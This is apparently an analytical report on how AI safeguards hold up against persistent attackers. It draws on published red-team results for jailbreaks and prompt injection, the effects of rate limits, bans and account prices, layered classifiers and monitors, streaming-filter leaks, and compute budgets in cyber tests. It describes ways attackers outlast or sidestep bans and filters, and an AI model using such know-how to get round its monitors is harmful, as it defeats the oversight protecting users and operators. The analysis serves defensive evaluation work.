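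The simulation also leaves out the cost of laundering the money and the risk of punishment. A 6% laundering fee would have wiped out the $218 profit, as would a one-in-1,000 chance of a punishment that the thief would pay $250,000 to avoid. A $35 million theft could cover such costs, though investigators would also work much harder to trace the money.

Xiao and colleagues describe their $4.6 million as a lower bound on the economic harm that these capabilities could enable. That seems fair as a measure of what the agents could do, but it doesn't hold as a measure of added harm, because human attackers robbed these contracts in real life. An agent that attacked first would have changed who took the money and perhaps how much, but many of the victims would have lost it anyway.

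A contract's owner doesn't need to search thousands of contracts to find a flawed one. Checking a single contract before deployment costs an average of $1.22, almost nothing compared with the money it may later hold. The tenfold disadvantage that Gervais and Zhou calculate therefore applies to outsiders who rely on bounties, not to owners. Owners still have to run the check, or at least be reachable when someone else does. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts, but one never replied and they found no way to contact the other.

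## Repeated attempts, rate limits and account bans

Attackers usually have to send every attempt to jailbreak a commercial AI model through the developer's service. The developer can slow those attempts down, charge for them and close the account that sends them. By contrast, someone who wants to rob a smart contract can copy the blockchain and practise in private for as long as they can pay for the computing. Most published jailbreak tests leave out the developer's limits and report only how success grows with the number of attempts.

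### Measured success over repeated tries

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, gives an early example of how repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. The testers attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the injections in AgentDojo. They chose five tasks for the hijacked agent, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. With one try per attack, the agent carried out the attacker's task 57% of the time on average. With 25 tries, the average rose to 80%.

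If each try independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.57)^25, or almost 100%. The measured rate was 80%, so all 25 tries failed in about a fifth of the cases. More tries might still have succeeded in some of these, since an attack with a 1% chance per try fails 25 times in a row 78% of the time.

Anthropic publishes similar figures in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. For the card on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Gray Swan tested the model with successful attacks from its spring contest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after 1 try, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. Anthropic also had Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, make up to 200 tries per scenario.

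The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 replaced the older Gray Swan benchmark, on which recent Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reports results at 1, 10 and 15 tries. The table compares some of these results with the formula's predictions. The Claude models in the table had no extra safeguards.

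| Test and model | Success per try | Tries | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Older Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Older Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Shade on coding agents, Opus 4.5 with thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% |
| New Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
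| New Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| Shade on coding agents, Opus 5 with thinking | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Shade on computer use, Opus 5 with thinking | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula gives too high a figure every time, and the error is larger when there are many tries. For Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark, it is about four points too high at ten tries and 36 points too high at 100.

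The switch from 100 tries to 15 also makes the newer figures look better than they would at 100. If Opus 5's 2% comes from a few weak scenarios that had already been breached by the 15th try, it would still be 2% at 100 tries. If all the scenarios were equally weak, it would reach about 13%. Anthropic's published results don't show which is closer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

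### Uneven targets and attackers who learn

Opus 5's computer-use results show why the formula fails. In this test, the agent clicks and types on a screen. Shade made 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was roughly 7.5% per try in that scenario, and none of the 2,600 tries at the other 13 succeeded.

The coding test had almost the same success rate per try, but its successes, about 45 in 8,000 tries, were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. A persistent attacker would therefore succeed in about a third of the coding scenarios but only 7% of the computer-use ones. The computer-use weakness may also be easier to fix, since the developer has one weak scenario to study instead of 13.

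A safeguard can lower an attacker's success rate per try without stopping persistent attackers. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on, Anthropic's computer-use safeguards cut the success rate on a single try from 14.2% to 9.1%. Over 200 tries, however, Shade broke 13 of 14 scenarios (92.9%) with the safeguards and 12 (85.7%) without them. A difference of one scenario is probably noise, but there is no sign that the safeguards helped against 200 tries. The safeguards on Opus 5's coding agent did better, cutting the success rate per try from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to four.

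Learning makes an attacker's later tries more likely to succeed than the first. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another. The attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to practise on the system they mean to attack.

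An average over many tries can hide learning. A hypothetical attacker might have no chance of success in the first 100 tries and a 1% chance on each of the next 100. The average is 0.5% per try, and the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 63%, the same as for an attacker with a steady 0.5% chance. But a limit of 100 tries would stop the attacker who learns, while the steady attacker would still have a 39% chance of success. Limits on tries are therefore most useful against attackers who have to learn on the live system.

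Many attackers won't have to develop an attack from scratch on the target model. Shade's coding attacks on Opus 5 came from an attacker that had trained against earlier models in the same scenarios. Other attackers can start with one of the attack texts from the contest that worked on several models.

Successive models are also hard to compare when attackers improve between tests. Opus 4.5 with thinking on resisted all of Shade's computer-use attacks, and Anthropic responded by planning stronger ones. VentureBeat reports that in a similar setting, attacks on Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The newer model may have been weaker in this setting, or the attacks may have improved.

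### Rate limits, spending caps and bans

Anthropic describes the attacker in these tests as "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. This argument is reasonable, but the tables don't include any bans, so they can't show how much detection would have reduced the success rates. The effect depends on which limit the operator uses.

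A cap on requests per minute mostly slows an attacker down. At one request a minute, 500 tries take just over eight hours, and an attacker with a 0.5% chance per try has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten accounts working in parallel cut the time to 50 minutes. The delay can stop an attack only if the opportunity ends first, for example because the operator notices the failed attempts and fixes the flaw.

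A cap on total spending stops an account at least until the next billing period, but it applies equally to attackers and honest customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange of the average length that Sharma and colleagues used for Claude (19,300 tokens in and 600 out) would cost about 18 cents, and 500 tries would cost $89. A $50 cap would allow about 280 tries and lower the attacker's chance of success from 92% to 75%. The operator would have to set the cap below $4 to lower that chance to 10%.

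Bans target suspicious behaviour, so they can stop an attacker after a few tries without affecting most customers. How soon a ban takes effect depends on how often the safeguard flags the attacker's tries. If the operator bans accounts at the third flag, an attacker gets an average of six tries per account when the safeguard flags half of them, and 60 when it flags one in 20. Bans also don't stop a try that succeeds without being flagged.

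All three limits work best against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the customer. With an indirect prompt injection, the requests come from the victim's account, so banning it would punish the wrong person. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page. If each reading had a 0.2% chance of success, the attack would succeed twice on average when 1,000 agents read the page, without the attacker sending any requests to the service. Account limits can still hinder such an attacker who practises on their own account. To limit the attack itself, an operator would have to count suspicious emails or pages by source.

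### Counting suspicious requests over a session

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) estimated the possible effect of banning users after several flags. The researchers work at the security company Lakera, which runs an online game where players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. For five weeks in autumn 2024, they randomly assigned players to different models and tasks and shuffled the order of several defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

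The defences included instructions to the chatbot, a search for certain words, and a second call to the model to check for attacks. On an open-ended GPT-4 chatbot, successful players needed an average of 4.7 prompts to beat a short defensive instruction and 33.9 to beat a longer one. A limit of 20 prompts would therefore do little to protect the short instruction but could make the longer one much harder to beat.

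The researchers then took sessions in which a player had found the password with a final prompt that none of the checks caught. They reran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences and counted the flags. With the defences combined, ending the session at the third flag would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had usually triggered flags with clumsier prompts before they found one that worked.

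The 75% comes from a replay, and the players had never faced such a rule. Someone who knew about it would probably send fewer obvious attacks or start a new session after two flags. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker who prepares a text in advance and succeeds on the first try. The figure is best read as the benefit against people who experiment openly.

To estimate how the defences affect honest users, Pfister and colleagues tested them on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones they had written to cause false alarms, such as requests for good ways to protect a password. With GPT-4 and the combined defence, the false-alarm rate was 1.9% for the ordinary prompts and 26.3% for the borderline ones.

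If an honest user sends L requests, each with a chance f of a false alarm, and the operator ends the session at T flags, then:

P(session ends wrongly) = 1 − Σ C(L, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(L − k), summed over k from 0 to T − 1

Here C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the L requests raise an alarm. The sum is the chance of staying below the threshold. The table applies the formula to the measured false-alarm rates, with session lengths chosen for illustration.

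| Honest user's session | Wrongly ended at first flag | Wrongly ended at third flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary requests | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50 ordinary requests | 62% | 7% |
| 10 borderline requests | 95% | 51% |

Banning users only at the third flag nearly eliminates accidental bans in short, ordinary sessions, but a busy user can still reach three flags by accident. An operator who never reset the count would eventually ban almost every regular customer. The formula also assumes that false alarms are independent. Pfister and colleagues built their longer honest sessions by drawing prompts at random, whereas a security teacher may ask borderline questions all afternoon. The rule would mainly harm users like that.

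Even a low error rate can produce many wrongful bans when attackers are rare. Suppose a service handles a million honest sessions a day and 100 hostile ones. A rule that ends 0.1% of the honest sessions and 75% of the hostile ones would cut off 1,000 honest users to stop 75 attackers. That may be acceptable if the rule only ends the conversation, but probably not if it permanently closes the user's account.

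Pfister and colleagues turn this trade-off into a score. They weight the share of honest sessions that finish without a block by λ and the share of attackers who fail by 1 − λ, then choose the threshold with the highest total. On the borderline prompts, with λ at 0.4, the best threshold was two flags. The score leaves out some of the harm to users, because a defence can make answers worse without blocking them. GPT-4's median answer to a harmless prompt was about 15% shorter with the longer defensive instruction than without it.

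### The price of another account

An attacker who loses an account can open or buy another, so how much protection a ban gives depends largely on the price of accounts. In an invented example, an attacker has a 0.5% chance of success per try, and the operator bans each account after 20 tries. A three-flag rule would ban accounts after roughly that many tries if the safeguard flagged 15% of them. Each account gives the attacker a 9.5% chance of succeeding before the ban, so the attacker needs 1 ÷ 0.095, or about 10.5 accounts, on average. These accounts add about $105 to the cost of the attack at $10 each, or about $2,100 at $200 each.

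| Ban after | Average accounts needed | Added cost at $10 each | Added cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tries | 2.5 | $25 | $510 |
| 20 tries | 10.5 | $105 | $2,100 |
| 3 tries | 67 | $670 | $13,400 |

If each try also costs $1, a ban after 20 tries raises the payoff an attacker needs to break even from $200 to about $305 with cheap accounts and $2,300 with expensive ones. Even with cheap accounts, the ban would deter someone who expects to make $250 from a jailbreak, but it would make almost no difference to someone who expects $50,000.

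The operator can raise the attacker's cost by banning sooner or by making accounts harder to get. In this example, banning after three tries instead of 20 multiplies that cost by about six, while raising the price of an account from $10 to $200 multiplies it by 20. But banning sooner means acting on weaker evidence, so the operator bans more honest users. Identity checks also put off customers who want to start quickly or stay anonymous.

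The example treats every try as equally likely to work. If the attacker learns, later accounts have a better chance than the first ones, and the average number of accounts needed falls. Some targets never break, however many accounts the attacker uses. The operator can also learn from a ban by studying the flagged tries. Repairing the weakness the attacker was getting close to may stop the attack altogether, whatever accounts cost.

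### Whether limits hold in practice

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, offers some evidence that ordinary account limits have not kept organised groups out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that illicit distillation of its models takes place at industrial scale. Such copying needs a very large number of answers, so these groups have presumably spread their requests over many accounts or passed as large customers. This evidence depends on Anthropic's description being accurate, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

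Anthropic also says that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. To make up the loss, a distiller would need ten to 100 times as many accounts, assuming each one yielded the same reduced amount. That could well make the copying too expensive to be worthwhile. This reduction is much less informative about jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker may need only one answer rather than the steady supply a distiller needs.

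OpenAI's broader safety bounty pays people who report ways around account restrictions, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider its bans secure either. An automated attack that UK testers reported in February 2026 beat strongly defended systems, so even strong safeguards can fail against a program that keeps trying.

Developers are adding the other protections that the account example supports. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on security and biology work, mainly to organisations that apply through its verification programmes. An attacker would have to impersonate or compromise one of them, which is presumably much harder than opening an ordinary account. For Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, Anthropic's safeguards check for patterns of misuse across several requests. When they block a request about security or biology, an older model answers instead, so an honest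 user who triggers a false alarm gets a weaker answer but can continue the session.

Fewer false alarms also mean that a ban rule catches far fewer honest users. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the false-alarm rate for GPT-4 in Pfister and colleagues' experiment fell by the same proportion, the share of honest 50-request sessions that reached three flags would drop from 7% to about 0.9%. An operator could keep the same rule and ban fewer honest users, or adopt a stricter one that bans attackers sooner and bans as many honest users as before.

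Counting attempts over time requires keeping records, which some customers don't want. Anthropic stores most customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is also testing a system that monitors requests inside a business customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic retains nothing. Eligible customers can keep their zero-retention arrangements until they adopt this system. Until then, there is presumably less history for detecting a slow attack.

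Testers could measure the effect of bans without banning anyone by leaving the monitoring on and recording how many tries it flags before the first success. For example, if an attack takes 150 tries and the rule is to ban an account after three flags, the attacker would lose no accounts if the monitor flagged two tries and about 33 if it flagged 100. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, would need this count before it could treat bans as protection.

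## Response time: fast model settings and layered filters

An operator can wait for several suspicious requests before banning an account, but a filter has to check an answer while the user waits for it. Each check can add latency (the delay between a request and its answer) and computing costs, so an operator can't run every check on every answer.

Delay and computing don't always rise together. If an operator runs two checks at the same time, it pays for both, but the user waits only for the slower one. If it runs them one after the other and holds back the answer until both finish, the user waits for both. Delay matters most for agents, which may use a tool dozens of times in one task. A one-second check would hardly bother someone reading a single chat answer, but it would add 50 seconds to a task with 50 tool calls if the agent had to wait for it each time.

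### When a check can still prevent harm

The usual solution is to check all traffic cheaply and a small part of it thoroughly. A quick classifier scores every exchange, and most users get their answers with little or no extra delay. When it flags an exchange, a slower and more accurate classifier decides whether to block it. The average cost is:

average cost per exchange = cost of the quick check + share flagged × cost of the thorough check

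In one version that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the quick classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the thorough one and flagged about 10% of traffic for the thorough one. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 43% of the compute needed to check everything thoroughly. The quick classifier accounted for 77% of their combined compute because it checked every exchange.

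If the operator holds back each answer until the checks finish, the same formula gives the average delay. Suppose the quick check takes 0.1 seconds and the thorough one two seconds. The average wait is then 0.3 seconds, but the one exchange in ten that needs both checks waits 2.1 seconds. Many of those slower exchanges will probably come from the same people, such as chemists whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

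The thorough classifier only receives what the quick one flags, so operators set the quick one to flag too much rather than too little. This is acceptable because a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. Anthropic compares this to passing a customer's request to a manager.

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, so filters also have to work on unfinished text. They check it in batches and cut off the answer if it starts to look harmful, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. For example, if a model writes 100 tokens a second and a check running alongside it takes two seconds, about 200 tokens will appear before the block, which could be enough to reveal the one fact an attacker needs.

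A test can easily miss this leak. In some of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues graded the harmfulness of each complete answer but counted the attack as stopped if the filter flagged any part of it, even the last sentence. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

An agent can also pause before it acts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that asks users to confirm purchases and emails, and pauses on sensitive sites such as a bank's if the user looks away. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before all financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These tests measured the agent's own mistakes, so they don't show how often it would ask for confirmation after an attacker had hijacked it.

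Staff and slower software do some of the checking for misuse only after a conversation ends. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to question the model for weeks or months, so a review that takes several days could still interrupt the project. But this kind of review would be too late to stop an agent from forwarding a company's payroll file to a thief.

| When the check happens | What it can still prevent | What it cannot undo |
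|---|---|---|
| Before the answer starts | The whole answer | Nothing has happened yet, but the filter has only the request to judge |
| While the answer appears | The rest of the answer | Text the user has already read |
| Before an agent acts | The payment, message or deletion | Earlier actions in the same task |
| After the conversation | Further misuse by that account, and reuse of the attack | The answer or action itself |

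### Anthropic's redesigned classifiers

The original classifiers, which Anthropic tested in its first bounty, checked requests and answers separately. Some harmful answers look harmless without the request that produced them, so Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange classifier" that checks the two together. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run. They reduced the cost by putting a quick classifier in front of it, which they later replaced with a probe.

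A probe is a simple formula that turns the numbers inside a model into a score for harmfulness. The model already computes those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

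In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The table compares this system with the earlier ones. As before, a serious flaw is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Refusals of real traffic | Serious flaws / attackers' queries | Flaws per million queries |
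|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Quick classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the usable version of the original classifiers. Layering accounts for only part of this reduction. Adding the quick classifier and updating the models behind both checks cut the added computing by a factor of 5.4, but the updated exchange classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of three.

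Most of the drop in refusals came before the redesign. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05%, but the separate filters in the table already refused only 0.073%. Layering does explain how the final system can use a probe that flags about one exchange in 18 while refusing only one in 2,000.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because attackers found only one serious flaw in it. If it had the same flaw rate as the separate filters, 198,000 queries would uncover 3.7 flaws on average, and attackers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is good evidence that the cheaper system isn't much worse than the old one, but doesn't establish that it is almost four times as strong. Several test conditions also changed between versions.

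The bounty may have missed flaws too. The experts who found universal jailbreaks outside the programme were attacking the version with the quick classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether those experts also attacked the final version. The probe presumably adds almost no delay, but the paper reports no response times, including for the other 5.5% of exchanges.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

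OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. In April 2025 it added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" to its o3 and o4-mini models to catch requests about biological and chemical threats (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*). ChatGPT agent, released three months later, had a quick classifier in front of the monitor. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

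OpenAI's quick classifier checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, the slower reasoning model determines what kind of biological threat it might contribute to, if any, and whether the user may see it. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, but a topic filter also sends harmless content, such as biology students' homework, to the slower check. OpenAI doesn't report what share of traffic gets this check or how long it takes.

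It does report how accurate the two checks are. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI chose to favour catching more content, and accepts that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

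If both catch rates applied to the same content and the misses were independent, the pair would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured the two rates on different material. The reasoning monitor would probably do better on ordinary misuse than on these difficult examples, but a skilled attacker would also look for difficult cases. The 80% also excludes the further protection from the model's own training to refuse.

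OpenAI also acknowledges that users might briefly see forbidden biological information in the agent's visible steps or in a summary of its reasoning, even if the monitor then blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers this information unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm, but gives no measurements.

OpenAI tested its after-the-event review by running two days of red-team traffic through it. Every active red teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, although red teamers attack much more openly than a cautious criminal would. OpenAI doesn't say how long the bans took, so the test can't show how many answers an attacker would have got before being banned.

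OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes more layers for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical hacking abilities. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had already added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, so both companies now use this kind of check, which takes little compute. OpenAI also adjusts the live checks based on what it knows about an account, so a slow review can make later fast checks stricter. For accounts it considers risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitors examine more context.

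Other monitors look for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. If one pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action. When another company's software is using the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these checks can interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that this monitoring covers all outside use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". It gives no figures for the compute used or the delay.

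### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Reasoning mode also usually makes a model slower to respond, because the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Operators can switch this mode off for speed, and most models in the late-2025 injection contest ran with it off.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested a model with reasoning on and off as part of a Cisco comparison of 15 closed models and configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The comparison used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or building up to it gradually. The table shows nine of the 15 results. The single-prompt rates for the Amazon Nova models come from adding the published gaps to their multi-turn rates.

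| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

With reasoning on, Grok's multi-turn attack success rate fell by 44.8 percentage points, or about half, while its single-prompt rate fell by only about 30%. Each configuration faced an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, so the larger drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that reasoning is off by default, which is the weaker setting.

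Halving the attack success rate doesn't necessarily stop a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, four attempts with reasoning on would succeed at least once about 90% of the time, roughly the same as one attempt with reasoning off. In practice, the attacker would probably need more than four.

The kind of test also changed how the models ranked. Nova 2 Lite and Grok with reasoning off had nearly identical attack success rates on single prompts, but under multi-turn attack Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 and Grok the highest. GPT-5.4 did far better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but its multi-turn rate was three times as high. A buyer who saw only single-prompt results could easily choose the wrong model for a service that allows long conversations.

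All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. More turns shouldn't make an attacker less likely to succeed, because the attacker could always begin with the best single prompt. The difference probably comes from the tests. Cisco's researchers chose many of the single prompts because they often worked, and the multi-turn attacks used their own methods and mix of harmful requests. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase therefore isn't purely an effect of longer conversations either. The Grok comparison is stronger because both settings were given the same tests.

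Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from evidence that models need extra protection. Its researchers tested the models without the filters and operator instructions that deployed products often add. They acknowledge this and describe their results as comparative rather than causal. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", but the study didn't measure the size of the reduction. Conley and Chang also relied on existing judgements of which attacks had succeeded without rechecking them.

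Conley and Chang tested a setting rather than latency itself. They report neither response times nor the amount of reasoning, so their results can't show how much each extra second improves safety. Results from one model also can't show how reasoning affects others. When the organisers of the injection contest replayed old attacks on Kimi K2, turning thinking on made much less difference.

### The lack of timed experiments

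None of these studies varied only the time available to a safeguard or an attacker. In the closest experiment on safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues varied how often the probe triggered the slower classifier. They used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming. At some settings, the combination stopped more attacks than the slower classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. But they measured computation instead of time, and attackers couldn't adapt because the exchanges were already recorded.

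There is even less evidence about the effect of how much time attackers get. Time limits varied widely in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, but so did the targets, pay and rules. Response time seems to be the least measured of the four test conditions.

An operator could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning attackers to three versions of the same filter, which would have half a second, two seconds or ten seconds to judge each answer. It would need to record how many attacks succeeded and how much harmful text the attackers saw before each block. It could also run the three versions on ordinary traffic and count how many users gave up waiting.

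## Compute budgets, tools and defenders in cyber tests

Testers know far more about the effect of computing power than of response time, mostly because of hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In these tests an agent may work alone for hours, and the tester pays for every token the model reads or writes. To control the cost, testers set a token budget and stop the run when the agent uses it up.

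A token budget covers fewer steps than its size suggests, because a model usually rereads the record of its earlier steps before taking the next one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 250 steps of one software test use up to 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would last 39 steps.

The harness also limits how far an agent can get. If the harness can't shorten the record of the run, the agent has to stop once that record is longer than the model can read at once, even if most of the budget is left.

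When a run fails under a cap, the tester learns only that the model failed within that cap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on six hacking tasks that AISI estimates would each take an expert eight hours or more. Capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too.

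### What happens when the budget grows

AISI's joint exercise with EU and Australian testers found almost no benefit from doubling the token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that such results were normal until late 2025. Longer runs mostly cost more without improving results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

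AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, then ran some of their private tasks on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. All the models did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose above 10 million tokens.

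In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so gaining another five points would require nearly doubling the budget again.

An attacker with 50 million tokens could also split them across 25 short runs. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, much better than 30%. But the 5% is an average over many tasks, and short runs probably won't solve a task that has only been solved after 10 million tokens. AISI also warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

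McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested whether larger budgets also help outside hacking. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. They added computing in three ways:

- They raised the token budget to between 5 million and 30 million per run.
- When the record passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could continue.
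- The agent could submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half of the runs it learned after each answer whether it was right.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two columns of gains overlap, because later answers also use more tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
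| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget grows from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The gains in the table are smaller because it starts from the largest budgets that other testers use. Most of the improvement therefore comes within budgets that some testers already allow. On HealthBench, a larger budget made almost no difference.

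Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the agent answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by nine points when it was not. AISI gave its agents the same kind of feedback in the hacking tests. This is fairly realistic, because someone who breaks into a computer can usually tell that the attack worked.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 small hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, considers a single score adequate if performance levels off at a modest budget. Otherwise, it recommends accounting for the returns to extra spending. METR adds that an agent may work differently if it knows how long it has, though nobody knows how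 large that effect is.

### Cost per run

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over in many steps. The first range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

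AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. With 100 million tokens per run, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. A later version finished six of ten, and also finished three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, an industrial equipment range that no model had completed before. The rise from three to six could be luck, but the Cooling Tower results suggest the later version was stronger.

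These budgets are more expensive for testers than for attackers, because testers pay for many runs on each model, while an attacker with one target needs to pay for only a few. In the March study, an attempt at a small task, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for every model tested.

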